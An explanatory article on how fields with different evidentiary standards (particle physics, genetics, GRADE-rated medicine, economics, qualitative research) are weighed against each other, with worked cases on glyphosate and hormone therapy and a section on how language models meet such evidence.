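# How language models weigh conflicting findings from fields with different standards of evidence

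## What different fields count as good evidence

Scientific fields differ in what they require before they accept a finding. This requirement, a field's evidentiary standard, can be a study design, a statistical threshold or a form of argument. The differences matter mainly when someone has to draw one conclusion from several fields, a task people now often give to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

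In an invented example, researchers use four methods to study whether pupils learn more if school starts an hour later. In a randomized trial across forty schools, exam marks do not change after a year. In a cohort study of 30,000 pupils over several years, marks are clearly higher where schools start late. A theoretical model of the adolescent body clock predicts a gain for older pupils and none for younger ones. In interviews, pupils and teachers report that mornings go better and homework goes worse. All four results could occur without anyone having made a mistake.

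### Four kinds of evidence

Experiments are best at showing what an intervention causes. In a randomized trial, participants are assigned to groups by chance, so the groups differ only by luck in everything besides the intervention, including things nobody thought to measure. This guards against confounding, where a third factor such as family income affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Trials can still go wrong if staff foresee who will get which treatment, participants know which group they are in, or many drop out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who rate medical evidence, gives an example involving corticosteroids for people in hospital with pneumonia. The combined estimate from six weaker trials was that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, but the estimate from three sounder trials was one day. Even a sound trial can be too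 short or too small to catch a rare harm.

In observational studies, researchers record what people do and what happens to them, without assigning anyone to a treatment or exposure. These studies suit exposures that would be unethical to assign, harms that are rare or slow to appear, and questions about whether a trial's result holds in ordinary life. Guyatt and colleagues cite the records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per thousand went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per thousand with a perforated bowel. Such events almost never happen spontaneously, so a comparison group would have added very little. Most questions do need a comparison group, and the groups may differ in other ways that affect the result. Several studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and the more coffee people drank, the higher their risk. Smoking explained the link, because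 heavier smokers drank more coffee. The school cohort could have a similar problem if richer districts were the ones that changed their start times.

A theory derives consequences from assumptions. It explains why an effect should occur and predicts what would happen in conditions nobody has tried. It also gives researchers reason to doubt a measurement that clashes with most of what they know. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, writes that if neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, a physicist would tend to suspect an unnoticed fault in the measurement before giving up causality. Physicists on the OPERA experiment reported such neutrinos in 2011 and later found a loose fibre-optic cable. Even with a sound derivation, a theory fails when an assumption is false or a mechanism is missing, as in the body-clock model, which includes sleep but leaves out homework.

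Qualitative research uses interviews, focus groups and field observation to show how people experience something and why they act as they do. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018) connects this to practical questions such as whether people will accept a programme and whether anyone can carry it out. Qualitative research guards against measuring an outcome precisely while misunderstanding what produced it. In the school case, homework comes up only in the interviews, and lost homework might explain why better mornings did not raise marks in the trial. Qualitative work goes wrong when researchers recruit a narrow set of people, ignore their own influence on the answers, or draw broad conclusions from accounts with little detail. Twenty interviews also cannot establish how common an experience is.

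### Thresholds

Some fields express their standard of evidence as a number, usually a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Others require a particular kind of argument.

| Field | What a finding usually has to meet | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Five sigma, p of about 3×10⁻⁷ | Chance peaks among very many places searched |
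| Genome-wide studies | p below 5×10⁻⁸ | Chance hits among about a million tests |
| Much of psychology and medicine | p below 0.05 | Chance in a single planned comparison |
| Empirical economics | A credible source of as-if-random variation | Confounding |
| Qualitative research | Adequate data and a coherent fit between data and finding | Reading too much into thin accounts |

The sigma in the first row is a standard deviation of the bell curve. A five-sigma excess corresponds to a p-value of 2.87×10⁻⁷, or about one chance in 3.5 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument for the five-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. New particles showed up as bumps in graphs at the time, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone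 yields a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists could expect several false ones every year. At five sigma they could expect one every 35 years. Judging graphs by eye was no substitute for the threshold. Luis Alvarez described a program that hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. Its first user picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

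False signals are still a danger in particle physics. Two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, saw signs of a new particle at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. Either result would have easily met the usual standard in psychology, but *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) records that the signal disappeared when more data came in.

Geneticists face the same problem and correct for it with a stricter significance threshold. A genome-wide study tests common variants across the whole genome for a link with a disease. According to *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource*, each stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent, and the genome has some 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests or a little more. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by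 a million tests gives the geneticists' threshold of 5×10⁻⁸. Many real genetic signals fall short of this threshold, according to *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, which also mentions a proposal among statisticians to tighten the ordinary standard for a single test from 0.05 to 0.005.

The 5% significance level is only a convention. Grosso and colleagues note that the statistician Ronald Fisher presented it as a matter of convenience. In 2016, the American Statistical Association declined to recommend any universal threshold.

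Besides the number of tests, thresholds depend on the consequences of an error and the prior plausibility of the claim. A false discovery in particle physics can send a whole community looking for a particle that does not exist, whereas a physicist who wrongly rules a particle out can expect someone to find it later. Physicists therefore accept 95% confidence for exclusions. Lyons suggests three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, five for the Higgs boson, and more than eight for neutrinos faster than light. He offers these figures to provoke discussion, but they show how much thresholds could justifiably vary within one field. He also argues that other fields could not simply copy physicists' thresholds, because probabilities of one in millions are meaningful only if the assumed distribution holds far out in its tails. Physicists have some grounds to believe this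 of particle counts, but statisticians rarely believe it of other data.

Even a very small p-value does not rule out bias. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that a five-sigma result in physics effectively rules out chance, but an unnoticed systematic error can produce a false discovery at any level of significance. Lyons adds that if physicists underestimate their systematic uncertainties by half where those dominate, a claimed five-sigma result is really only 2.5 sigma.

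Empirical economists worry mostly about this second danger. They report p-values, but they tend to argue about what they call identification, meaning whether the treatment was assigned almost at random. The American draft lottery of the Vietnam years is a standard case. Birth dates determined who was called first, so men with high and low numbers should have differed in little else, and economists could compare their later earnings. An economist would not be much persuaded by a p-value of 10⁻⁷ from the school cohort if richer districts chose the later start, nor would a particle physicist by a perfect lottery with p = 0.03. Because the two are guarding against different errors, the rows of the table cannot be ranked on a single scale from lax to strict.

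### Systematic reviews and GRADE

In a systematic review, reviewers decide on the question, which studies to include, where to search and how to appraise what they find before they look at results. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of health research, allows a single review to use separate criteria for harms, economic issues and qualitative questions.

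A pooled estimate still needs a statement of how far to trust it. The most widely adopted method for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organizations use it, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) set out the steps in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*.

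Reviewers rate each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high. Observational studies start at low, because of confounding and because the people who receive a treatment may differ from those who do not, a head start for trials that *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes some critics dispute. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, normally by one level each and by two for a very serious problem:

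- Risk of bias. The design or conduct of the studies probably distorted the result. The evidence on surgery for slipped discs lost two levels because it came down to one study, in which staff could foresee the allocation and the surgeon, who knew who had been operated on, judged the outcome.
- Inconsistency. Results vary widely and nobody can explain why. If there is a good explanation, such as sicker patients benefiting more, reviewers may split the evidence into groups.
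- Indirectness. The studies deal with other people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes than the question does, for example heart patients who nearly all have diabetes as well.
- Imprecision. Few participants or few events leave a range that includes both worthwhile benefit and harm.
- Publication bias. Studies with unwelcome results are missing. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. It judged 38 positive, and 37 of those reached print. Of the other 36, 22 never did, and 11 appeared in print as positive.

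A small body of research on compression stockings for long flights received three different evidence ratings, depending on the outcome. Stockings cut the risk of blood clots without symptoms by about 90%, and Schünemann and colleagues report a high rating for that evidence. The rating drops to moderate for clots in surface veins, because the estimate does not rule out a small increase. It drops to low for swelling, because nobody had validated the swelling scale and people knew who was wearing stockings.

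Three things can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies. The first is a large effect. Studies of cyclists found that the odds of head injury were about 70% lower with a helmet, which was enough to raise the rating of the evidence from low to moderate. The second is a dose-response gradient. People taking the painkiller rofecoxib had 1.33 times the risk of heart and circulation problems at doses below 25 mg a day, and 2.19 times the risk at higher doses. The third is that every plausible bias would have hidden the effect. In data on 38 million patients, death rates were higher in for-profit than in non-profit hospitals, although the non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

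In 2025 GRADE's developers began to publish a shorter version, Core GRADE. Guyatt (2025) explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of papers had left the guidance out of date and badly organized. Core GRADE keeps only the first two reasons to rate up. For large effects, reviewers consider raising the rating one level if the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2.

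Even the starting level depends on who is rating. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed bias checklist, may start observational studies at high, but should then nearly always take off two levels for the lack of randomization. *Occupational Noise and Hypertension Risk* followed an adaptation called the Navigation Guide and started observational evidence at moderate. The same cohort studies could therefore be rated a level higher or lower solely because of the method the reviewers used.

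In the school case, the trial would be the strongest evidence under GRADE on exam marks after one year. The trial provides no direct evidence on marks after several years, and the cohort evidence would probably be rated low certainty. GRADE has no starting level for the body-clock model or the interviews.

### GRADE-CERQual

For interviews a separate procedure exists: GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research), in development since 2010. An ordinary GRADE rating expresses how close an estimate probably lies to the true effect, and a qualitative finding usually contains no estimate. Lewin and colleagues therefore define confidence as the extent to which a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Reviewers judge each finding on four components:

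- methodological limitations: concerns about how researchers designed or carried out the studies behind the finding;
- coherence: how clear and well supported the fit is between the data and the finding;
- adequacy: how rich and how plentiful the data are;
- relevance: how well the people and settings in the studies match those in the question.

Every finding starts with a rating of high confidence, and reviewers can only lower it. In the second paper under the same title, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) advise against numerical scores because they would make the judgements look more precise than they are. In one of their examples, the finding that health workers used physical force on women in childbirth drew on 15 studies from ten countries and kept its high rating despite moderate flaws in method. Another finding, that staff restrained women with bed restraints and mouth gags, came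 from two studies with thin data and was rated very low. The low rating may only mean that few researchers have looked for restraint, so it does not mean that restraint is rare.

Both procedures use the same four words, so a reader could easily take them for one scale. A "high" rating for a set of trials means that the estimate is probably close to the truth, whereas for a set of interviews it means that the description is probably faithful, even if the interviews don't show how often the thing happens or what causes it.

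### How a language model meets such evidence

A language model gets evidence from its training and from its prompt. During training, software adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and the model retains associations from a study rather than a stored copy with its methods section. Evidence enters the prompt when a user pastes in papers or when a search system finds documents and inserts them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The prompt can include a description of a study's design, but Frihat and Fuhr (2024) note in *Supporting Evidence-Based Medicine by Finding Both Relevant and Significant Works* that few medical papers state their level of evidence. Their software classified more than 26 million abstracts, placing 41% in the lowest of seven levels and 7% in each of the top two. Search systems can also apply a field's standard before the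 model receives any documents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Med-R2* a system that ranks medical documents on a nine-level evidence hierarchy and removes the lower-ranked ones when documents conflict on the facts. A model that receives documents through such a filter might never get the school cohort, let alone the interviews.

A model's prior is the answer it would give before seeing any documents, and it still affects the answer after the model reads them. The model computes each next word from its weights and the prompt together, and nothing in that computation guarantees that the documents will override the prior. If thousands of web pages in the training data link late school starts to better marks, a trial in the prompt that finds otherwise has to outweigh their combined influence. Some resistance to new evidence is reasonable, as with the physicist who doubts the faster-than-light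 neutrino. But the physicist's doubt rests on a well-tested theory, while a model's prior may depend as much on how often people repeated a claim as on how well anyone tested it. The prior may also predate the newest study.

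## Can one ranking of evidence serve every field?

An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how far people should trust their results, usually with randomized trials near the top. GRADE contains a mild one, since trials start at a higher level than observational studies. Under a strict one, a person or a language model with the four school studies in hand would take the trial's answer and set the others aside. The argument for doing that has three steps:

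1. Confounding is the main threat to causal claims.
2. Randomization removes confounding on average.
3. So when a randomized result conflicts with a result of another kind, the randomized one should prevail.

Some well-known medical reversals count in its favour. Alaa, Phillips and colleagues (2024) retell two of them in *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies*. In the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease, but randomized trials later contradicted them. One large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, stopped early because women on hormones had a higher risk of heart disease and breast cancer. In the early 2000s, observational studies linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to a much lower risk of several cancers, but trials found no effect on cancer.

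### Threats other than confounding

Those cases support the conclusion better than they support the first premise. Analysts who re-examined the hormone studies found that the researchers had asked a different question from the one tested in the trials. They had compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them, and had left out women who had a nonfatal heart attack within two years of starting treatment. The trials compared women who started hormones with women who did not, so their results included early harm. In the statin studies, the researchers did not set a proper starting point for follow-up and counted time in which a patient could not, by definition, have had the outcome. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias.

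Neither fault is confounding in the usual sense, and researchers could have avoided both without randomizing anyone. Trials normally avoid them because everyone's follow-up starts on the day of assignment. A reader who followed a hierarchy of evidence would have chosen the right side both times, but would have misunderstood what went wrong if they blamed confounding.

Confounding also matters less in some fields than in others. A particle physicist worries about peaks in the data that arise by chance and about a badly understood detector, while an interviewer worries about accounts that lack detail. Colquhoun (2011) defends randomized trials against philosophers in *In Praise of Randomisation*, but even he sees no important problem about the nature of evidence in most laboratory experiments. A ranking built around confounding is little help in comparing two detectors or two sets of interviews.

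### What randomization removes

The second premise depends on the words "on average". In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, Worrall (2002) argued against the stronger claim that randomization makes two groups alike. Any one factor will probably be balanced, but patients differ in indefinitely many ways, so the chance that the groups differ on at least one of them may be high. For example, if a hundred independent factors each had a 5% chance of serious imbalance, at least one would be seriously imbalanced in more than 99% of trials.

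The statistician Stephen Senn had an answer. Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, points out that researchers are interested in only one variable, not indefinitely many. In a trial that variable is the outcome, and a little algebra shows why this matters. Write *u* for everything about a school, apart from its start time, that affects its exam marks. Then:

observed difference = true effect + (average *u* in late schools − average *u* in the others)

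When *n* schools are randomly assigned to each group, the bracketed term averages zero and has a typical size of σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the spread of marks among schools in the same group. Researchers can measure σ without identifying the causes behind *u*, however many there are, because σ already includes their combined effect. If σ is 5 marks and each group has 20 schools, the typical imbalance is 1.6 marks and the 95% margin of error is about 3 marks either way.

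Worrall was right that randomized groups are rarely equal, as Deaton and Cartwright (2017) also argue in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*. The margin of error allows for this, as Senn pointed out, but it can be wide. Suppose the school cohort, with its 30,000 pupils, has a typical chance error of only 0.3 marks. Its estimate would then be closer to the truth than the trial's, on average, if its bias were below about 1.5 marks. The best reason to prefer the trial is that nobody knows the size of that bias, but this reason weakens as trials get smaller and observational studies get better.

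### From one trial to other places

Deaton and Cartwright's objection to the third premise is harder to answer. A trial estimates an average effect among its participants, who are usually a selected group and sometimes a convenience sample. Deaton and Cartwright hold that anyone who applies the estimate to another group has to justify doing so.

In a famous education experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s, researchers randomly assigned pupils to small or ordinary classes, and pupils in the small classes did better. When California cut class sizes across the state from 1996, it had to hire thousands of inexperienced teachers quickly, and the gains were much less clear. The Tennessee result was sound, but it came from schools that had enough teachers and rooms.

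The same thing can happen with late school starts. Suppose starting later adds 4 marks for older pupils and nothing for younger ones, as the body-clock model might predict. A trial in which 10% of pupils are older would find an average gain of 0.4 marks, which its researchers would probably report as no effect. In a district where 80% are older, the average gain would be 3.2 marks. Predicting that gain from the trial requires knowing that the effect depends on age. Here that knowledge comes from theory, which a strict hierarchy of evidence ranks last or leaves out.

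Defenders of hierarchies can reply that cohorts also come from particular places, and that GRADE already has reviewers mark evidence down for indirectness. Both points are fair, but they weaken the third premise to the claim that a randomized result should prevail when its participants and conditions resemble those in the question. Deaton and Cartwright do not want to abandon trials, which can persuade a distrustful audience because they need few assumptions. But they think needing few assumptions is also a drawback for science that ought to build on what people already know. Senn (2013), writing against Worrall, also says that trials cannot meet all our needs for evidence.

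### Ranking by design

Stegenga (2014), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, rejects evidence hierarchies altogether, including the latest and most sophisticated versions. One difficulty is how to interpret the ranking. It cannot mean that every trial is better than every cohort study, since a trial in which half the participants drop out may be nearly worthless. If the ranking means that trials are typically better, it can guide a guess about a study whose details nobody has examined. Once someone has read the methods section and knows about the dropouts, that guess is no longer needed, and raising or lowering the study's weight again because of its design would count the same consideration twice.

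In *Are hierarchies history?*, Blunt reports sometimes hearing that rigid hierarchies are a thing of the past, and acknowledges that GRADE rates evidence in a more sophisticated way than the old lists did. But in *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt objects to two assumptions behind hierarchies of any kind: that people can appraise each piece of evidence in isolation, and that decisions based on the strongest evidence are the most likely to be good. The school interviews are a case against the first assumption. On their own they are weak evidence about exam marks, but the lost homework mentioned in them may explain the trial's result.

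Many questions have no randomised trial to put at the top of a ranking. Alaa and colleagues list patients who cannot consent, deadly diseases with no existing treatment, and emergencies in which people would die waiting for a trial. In 2021 the US drug regulator approved tacrolimus for preventing organ rejection after lung transplants, based on a patient registry compared with records of earlier patients. Alaa and colleagues say this was the first time the regulator's drug centre had accepted an observational study as the main proof that a treatment works. Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, but scientists do not doubt the link between smoking and lung cancer.

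### Evidential pluralism

The main alternative is to drop the ranking and specify what a causal claim requires. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that researchers in the health sciences normally have to establish two things before they can claim that A causes B: a correlation between A and B that remains after they allow for other causes, and a mechanism by which A could produce B. Yafeng Shan and Williamson later extended this proposal, known as the Russo–Williamson thesis, to the social sciences under the name evidential pluralism. They concluded that reviewers should examine studies of mechanisms alongside studies of association, not treat them as background.

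Evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism each cover a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from bias or a hidden common cause, and knowing a mechanism makes that explanation less likely. A mechanism may be real and still make no overall difference, because a second one cancels it. In the school case, extra sleep could raise marks while doing less homework lowers them by as much, and only measuring the marks would show the net effect.

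Critics first object that doctors knew aspirin relieved pain long before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how in 1971. Pluralists answer that researchers need only have reason to believe that some mechanism exists, even if they cannot describe it, and that a large, well-run trial can provide that reason. That answer saves the thesis, but if one trial can establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism, a pluralist and a believer in hierarchies will often accept the same claims on the same evidence.

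A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. A randomized trial then found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Cases like this are why the founders of evidence-based medicine ranked reasoning from mechanisms so low. Pluralists sensibly advise looking at both correlations and mechanisms, but they still need to explain how to combine the two when they point in opposite directions.

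### The cancer agency's rule

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. Researchers cannot test this by deliberately exposing people in trials. IARC has an official procedure for combining evidence from different fields, set out in a document called the Preamble. IARC's *Preamble* (2006) was in force when the agency assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, and IARC (2019) contains the current version.

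A working group of scientists first rates three streams of evidence separately. Evidence from humans is sufficient if the group is reasonably confident that chance, bias and confounding do not explain the association. It is limited if a causal reading is credible but the group cannot exclude those explanations. Evidence from animals is usually sufficient if malignant tumours increase in two species, or in two independent studies of one. Mechanistic evidence is strong if, for example, several consistent studies show that the substance damages DNA. The group then combines the ratings. In outline, the current rule is:

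- Group 1, carcinogenic: sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals together with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people.
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic: at least two of limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence, with at least one of the two coming from people or human cells.
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic: as a rule, only one of those three.
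- Group 3, not classifiable: none of them.

IARC lowers a substance's classification when there is strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans. In 1999 it moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 because saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that people lack. IARC notes that strong mechanistic evidence has played an increasing part in its overall evaluations since 1991.

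Unlike a hierarchy, this rule lets two weaker streams that agree reach a class that neither would reach alone. The streams are still not equal, because good human evidence can settle the matter by itself. The rule also leaves most of the judgement to the people who decide whether a stream is "limited" or "sufficient".

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 IARC rated the human evidence limited, the animal evidence sufficient and the mechanistic evidence strong, which put glyphosate in Group 2A. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) compares how different bodies interpret each type of evidence.

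The human evidence mostly concerns farm workers and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The early studies asked people with and without the disease about past spraying, and most found some association. But some of these studies did not account for other pesticides, and people with cancer may remember their exposure differently. The Agricultural Health Study avoided the memory problem by enrolling pesticide applicators and then following them. Its updated analysis of more than 54,000 people, published after IARC's decision, found no association with any type of cancer. A 2019 meta-analysis combined the most heavily exposed groups from several studies, including this one, and found a 41% higher rate of lymphoma. EPA questioned the choice of those groups, but the meta-analysis's first author, Luoping Zhang, who has testified for plaintiffs suing over Roundup, called it common sense.

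In the animal studies, IARC relied partly on rare kidney tumours in male mice. EPA dismissed these tumours after a re-examination found one that earlier reviewers had missed in a mouse that had received no glyphosate. Critics also say that IARC did not allow properly for the number of comparisons, the problem that led geneticists to adopt their strict threshold. Portier, a toxicologist who advised IARC's working group in 2015 and later worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, counts 13 animal studies with enough detail to analyse. If each tested 20 kinds of tumour in males and females separately, up to 26 of the 520 comparisons would pass the 5% level by chance. It takes judgement to decide whether a particular tumour finding is one of those 26.

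IARC cited DNA damage and oxidative stress, a kind of chemical strain on cells, as strong mechanistic evidence. EPA found that glyphosate does not cause mutations when people swallow it. David Eastmond, a toxicologist, sat on a 2016 panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency. He told FactCheck.org that the panel had concentrated on studies of exposure by mouth because its task was to judge residues in food. Farm workers also get weedkiller on their skin, and some recent laboratory work suggests its other ingredients may do damage that glyphosate alone does not.

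The bodies also considered different studies. IARC uses only publicly available data, while regulators also use unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. Both policies are meant to promote transparency. Outsiders can check public studies, which is valuable here. In December 2025, a journal retracted an influential 2000 review of glyphosate's safety because an internal email suggested that Monsanto, then the maker of Roundup, had ghostwritten it. But published articles often lack the raw data that companies must give regulators. EPA (2026) invites the public to suggest further studies and asks for the underlying data too, or a way to get them.

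The usual explanation, that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk, accounts for only part of the disagreement. Hazard is whether something can cause cancer at some exposure, and risk is how likely it is to do so at the exposures people really have. This distinction helps explain why IARC differs from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which found no critical concerns in 2023. But according to EFSA's *Glyphosate* page, EFSA builds its risk assessment on a hazard assessment by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which does not consider exposure. ECHA therefore answered much the same question as IARC, and it decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant classification as a carcinogen.

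| Body | Question | Uses company studies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Hazard | No | Probably carcinogenic (2015) |
| ECHA | Hazard | Yes | No cancer classification (2022, upheld in 2026) |
| EFSA | Risk | Yes | No critical concerns (2023) |
| EPA | Hazard and risk | Yes | Not likely to be carcinogenic (2017); new assessment due in early 2027 |

EPA held that the human data did not allow a conclusion on lymphoma, that the treatment caused none of the animal tumours, and that the mechanistic evidence was negative. Under IARC's own rule, those ratings would put glyphosate in Group 3. The two agencies therefore differ mainly in how they rated each kind of evidence, and much less in how they combined the ratings. Their wording would still not match, because IARC abolished its category for "probably not carcinogenic" in 2019. IARC's rule also makes the 2015 result hard to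 overturn. Under the current version, glyphosate would stay in Group 2A even if a critic persuaded IARC to downgrade any one of the three kinds of evidence, since the other two would be enough.

The bodies still disagree despite new evidence. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported several kinds of cancer in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth, including at doses that EU regulators consider safe. The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to obtain the data, and EFSA (2026) published minutes of a meeting with two of the researchers. The German risk institute BfR objected that the study's design made it hard to compare with the many earlier ones. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA's committee decided on 8 September 2026 that the study did not change its conclusion. The EU's approval of glyphosate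 runs until December 2033.

Food Safety Magazine recounts that a US federal appeals court overturned EPA's safety decision on glyphosate in 2022 and that the agency withdrew it. EPA has since been preparing a new assessment. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that EPA and the health department agreed in September to widen the information EPA will use, and that EPA now expects to finish early next year. The US Supreme Court ruled for Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, in June 2026, but *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* (Maurin, 2026) explains that the case was about jurisdiction, not cancer.

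In November 2026 the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released three reviews of existing studies on glyphosate. Its researchers had planned to finish with formal ratings of the evidence but dropped that step, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page. They wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", and that the effects were mostly small and did not appear in every study. Without an official rating, each side drew its own conclusion. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, took the reviews as agreement with IARC in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), while Health Nerd took them as agreement with EPA in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026).

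### Hierarchies inside AI systems

Anyone who builds a hierarchy into software has to settle these disputes in advance, sometimes without noticing. *CKH* (Adib, Naved and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for building causal diagrams from three tiers of knowledge, with expert opinion at the bottom, data in the middle and peer-reviewed literature at the top. Each tier has a fixed weight, and a higher tier can reverse the direction of cause and effect that a lower one supports. Because the data tier includes data from randomized trials, a published observational study could overrule a trial's raw results, which most medical hierarchies would not allow. Adib and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, which does not show whether this order suits real disputes.

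A language model can apply a hierarchy using only a study's label and miss faults that should change the ranking. Alaa and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model that much stronger ones have since replaced, the full text of one of the statin studies. When they asked it to look for immortal time bias, it identified a plausible source, the study's definition of statin use. Without such cues, its answers were typically generic. Alaa and colleagues ran a few demonstrations, not a measured test, and did not examine conflicts between fields.

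Suppose a developer instructs a model to follow the evidence hierarchy, and a user asks whether glyphosate causes cancer. There is no randomized trial, so the model would turn to the next level of evidence, find the Agricultural Health Study and answer that there is no sign that it does. A model that applied IARC's rule to IARC's ratings of the evidence would answer "probably". Both models would be following their instructions correctly, but a user who saw only the answer could not tell that it depended on which rule the developer chose.

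## When two findings really conflict

A rule for ranking or combining evidence is useful only once someone has decided that two findings disagree. Findings conflict when they give different values for the same quantity under conditions so similar that they cannot both be right. In the school example, the trial lasted one year and the cohort study lasted several, so both results can be right if the gain in marks takes three years to appear. Dropping the cohort study because trials rank higher would then discard the only evidence of a gain, and averaging the two results would give a number that is not accurate for any period.

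Two good studies of the same quantity will almost never give identical estimates, so chance is the first explanation to check. Each estimate has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. If the two standard errors are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of the difference between the estimates is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). Chance alone may explain a difference less than about twice that size.

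### Conflicts that are only apparent

Even a larger gap does not prove that one of the findings is wrong. Some good illustrations come from the Nurses' Health Study, which began sending American nurses a questionnaire every two years in 1976. In 2000 Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, reported what had happened to the women who took hormones after menopause. Two findings can differ and both be right when the studies behind them differ in one of these respects:

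- Population. Trials of late school starts can disagree because their pupils differ in age.
- Dose. Nurses who took 0.625 mg of estrogen a day had 1.35 times the stroke risk of women who never took hormones. At 0.3 mg the figure was 0.54, though it rested on nine strokes and could be chance.
- Outcome. Nurses who took estrogen with progestin, a second hormone, had 0.64 times the risk of heart disease, 1.45 times the risk of stroke and 0.91 times the risk of the two combined. Three papers could truthfully report a benefit, a harm and little difference.
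- Time span. An operation can raise the risk of death in the first month and lower it over ten years.
- Comparison group. A new drug can beat a placebo in one study and fail to beat an older drug in another.
- Construct. Two fields may use one word for different things. A psychologist might measure stress with a questionnaire and a physiologist with a hormone in saliva, and the two measures need not move together. Hazard and risk caused some of this trouble over glyphosate.

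A difference in constructs is probably the hardest to notice, because people writing for colleagues seldom define a word they all use the same way.

The opposite mistake is to explain away every conflict, which a determined reader can do because any two studies differ in something. A difference becomes a good explanation when it predicts which way the results should differ and someone then checks that prediction. Epidemiologists did this check for hormone therapy and heart disease.

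### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Grodstein and colleagues followed 70,533 postmenopausal nurses for up to 20 years. Compared with women who had never taken hormones, current users had 0.61 times the risk of a heart attack or coronary death, and those taking estrogen with progestin had 0.64 times the risk. The researchers had reasons to doubt that confounding explained this. Adjusting for smoking, weight and other risk factors raised the figure for current users only from 0.54 to 0.61, and the results were much the same in earlier analyses of women who all saw a doctor regularly.

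In the Women's Health Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen with progestin or to a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and here it means much the same as a relative risk. Each year, there were 39 cases per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo.

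Because 0.64 and 1.24 are ratios, the gap between them is the difference of their logarithms, ln 1.24 − ln 0.64 = 0.66. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the two published confidence intervals, is about 0.18. The gap is 3.7 times the standard error, and chance would produce one at least that large in about 1 of 5,000 pairs of studies if both studies measured the same thing without bias.

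The two studies measured risk over different periods of hormone use. In the trial, which followed women from the start of treatment, the hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year, between 1.25 and 1.45 in each of the next four, and 0.70 from the sixth year on. In the study of nurses, women who had already taken hormones for at least five years contributed more than half of the follow-up time of current users.

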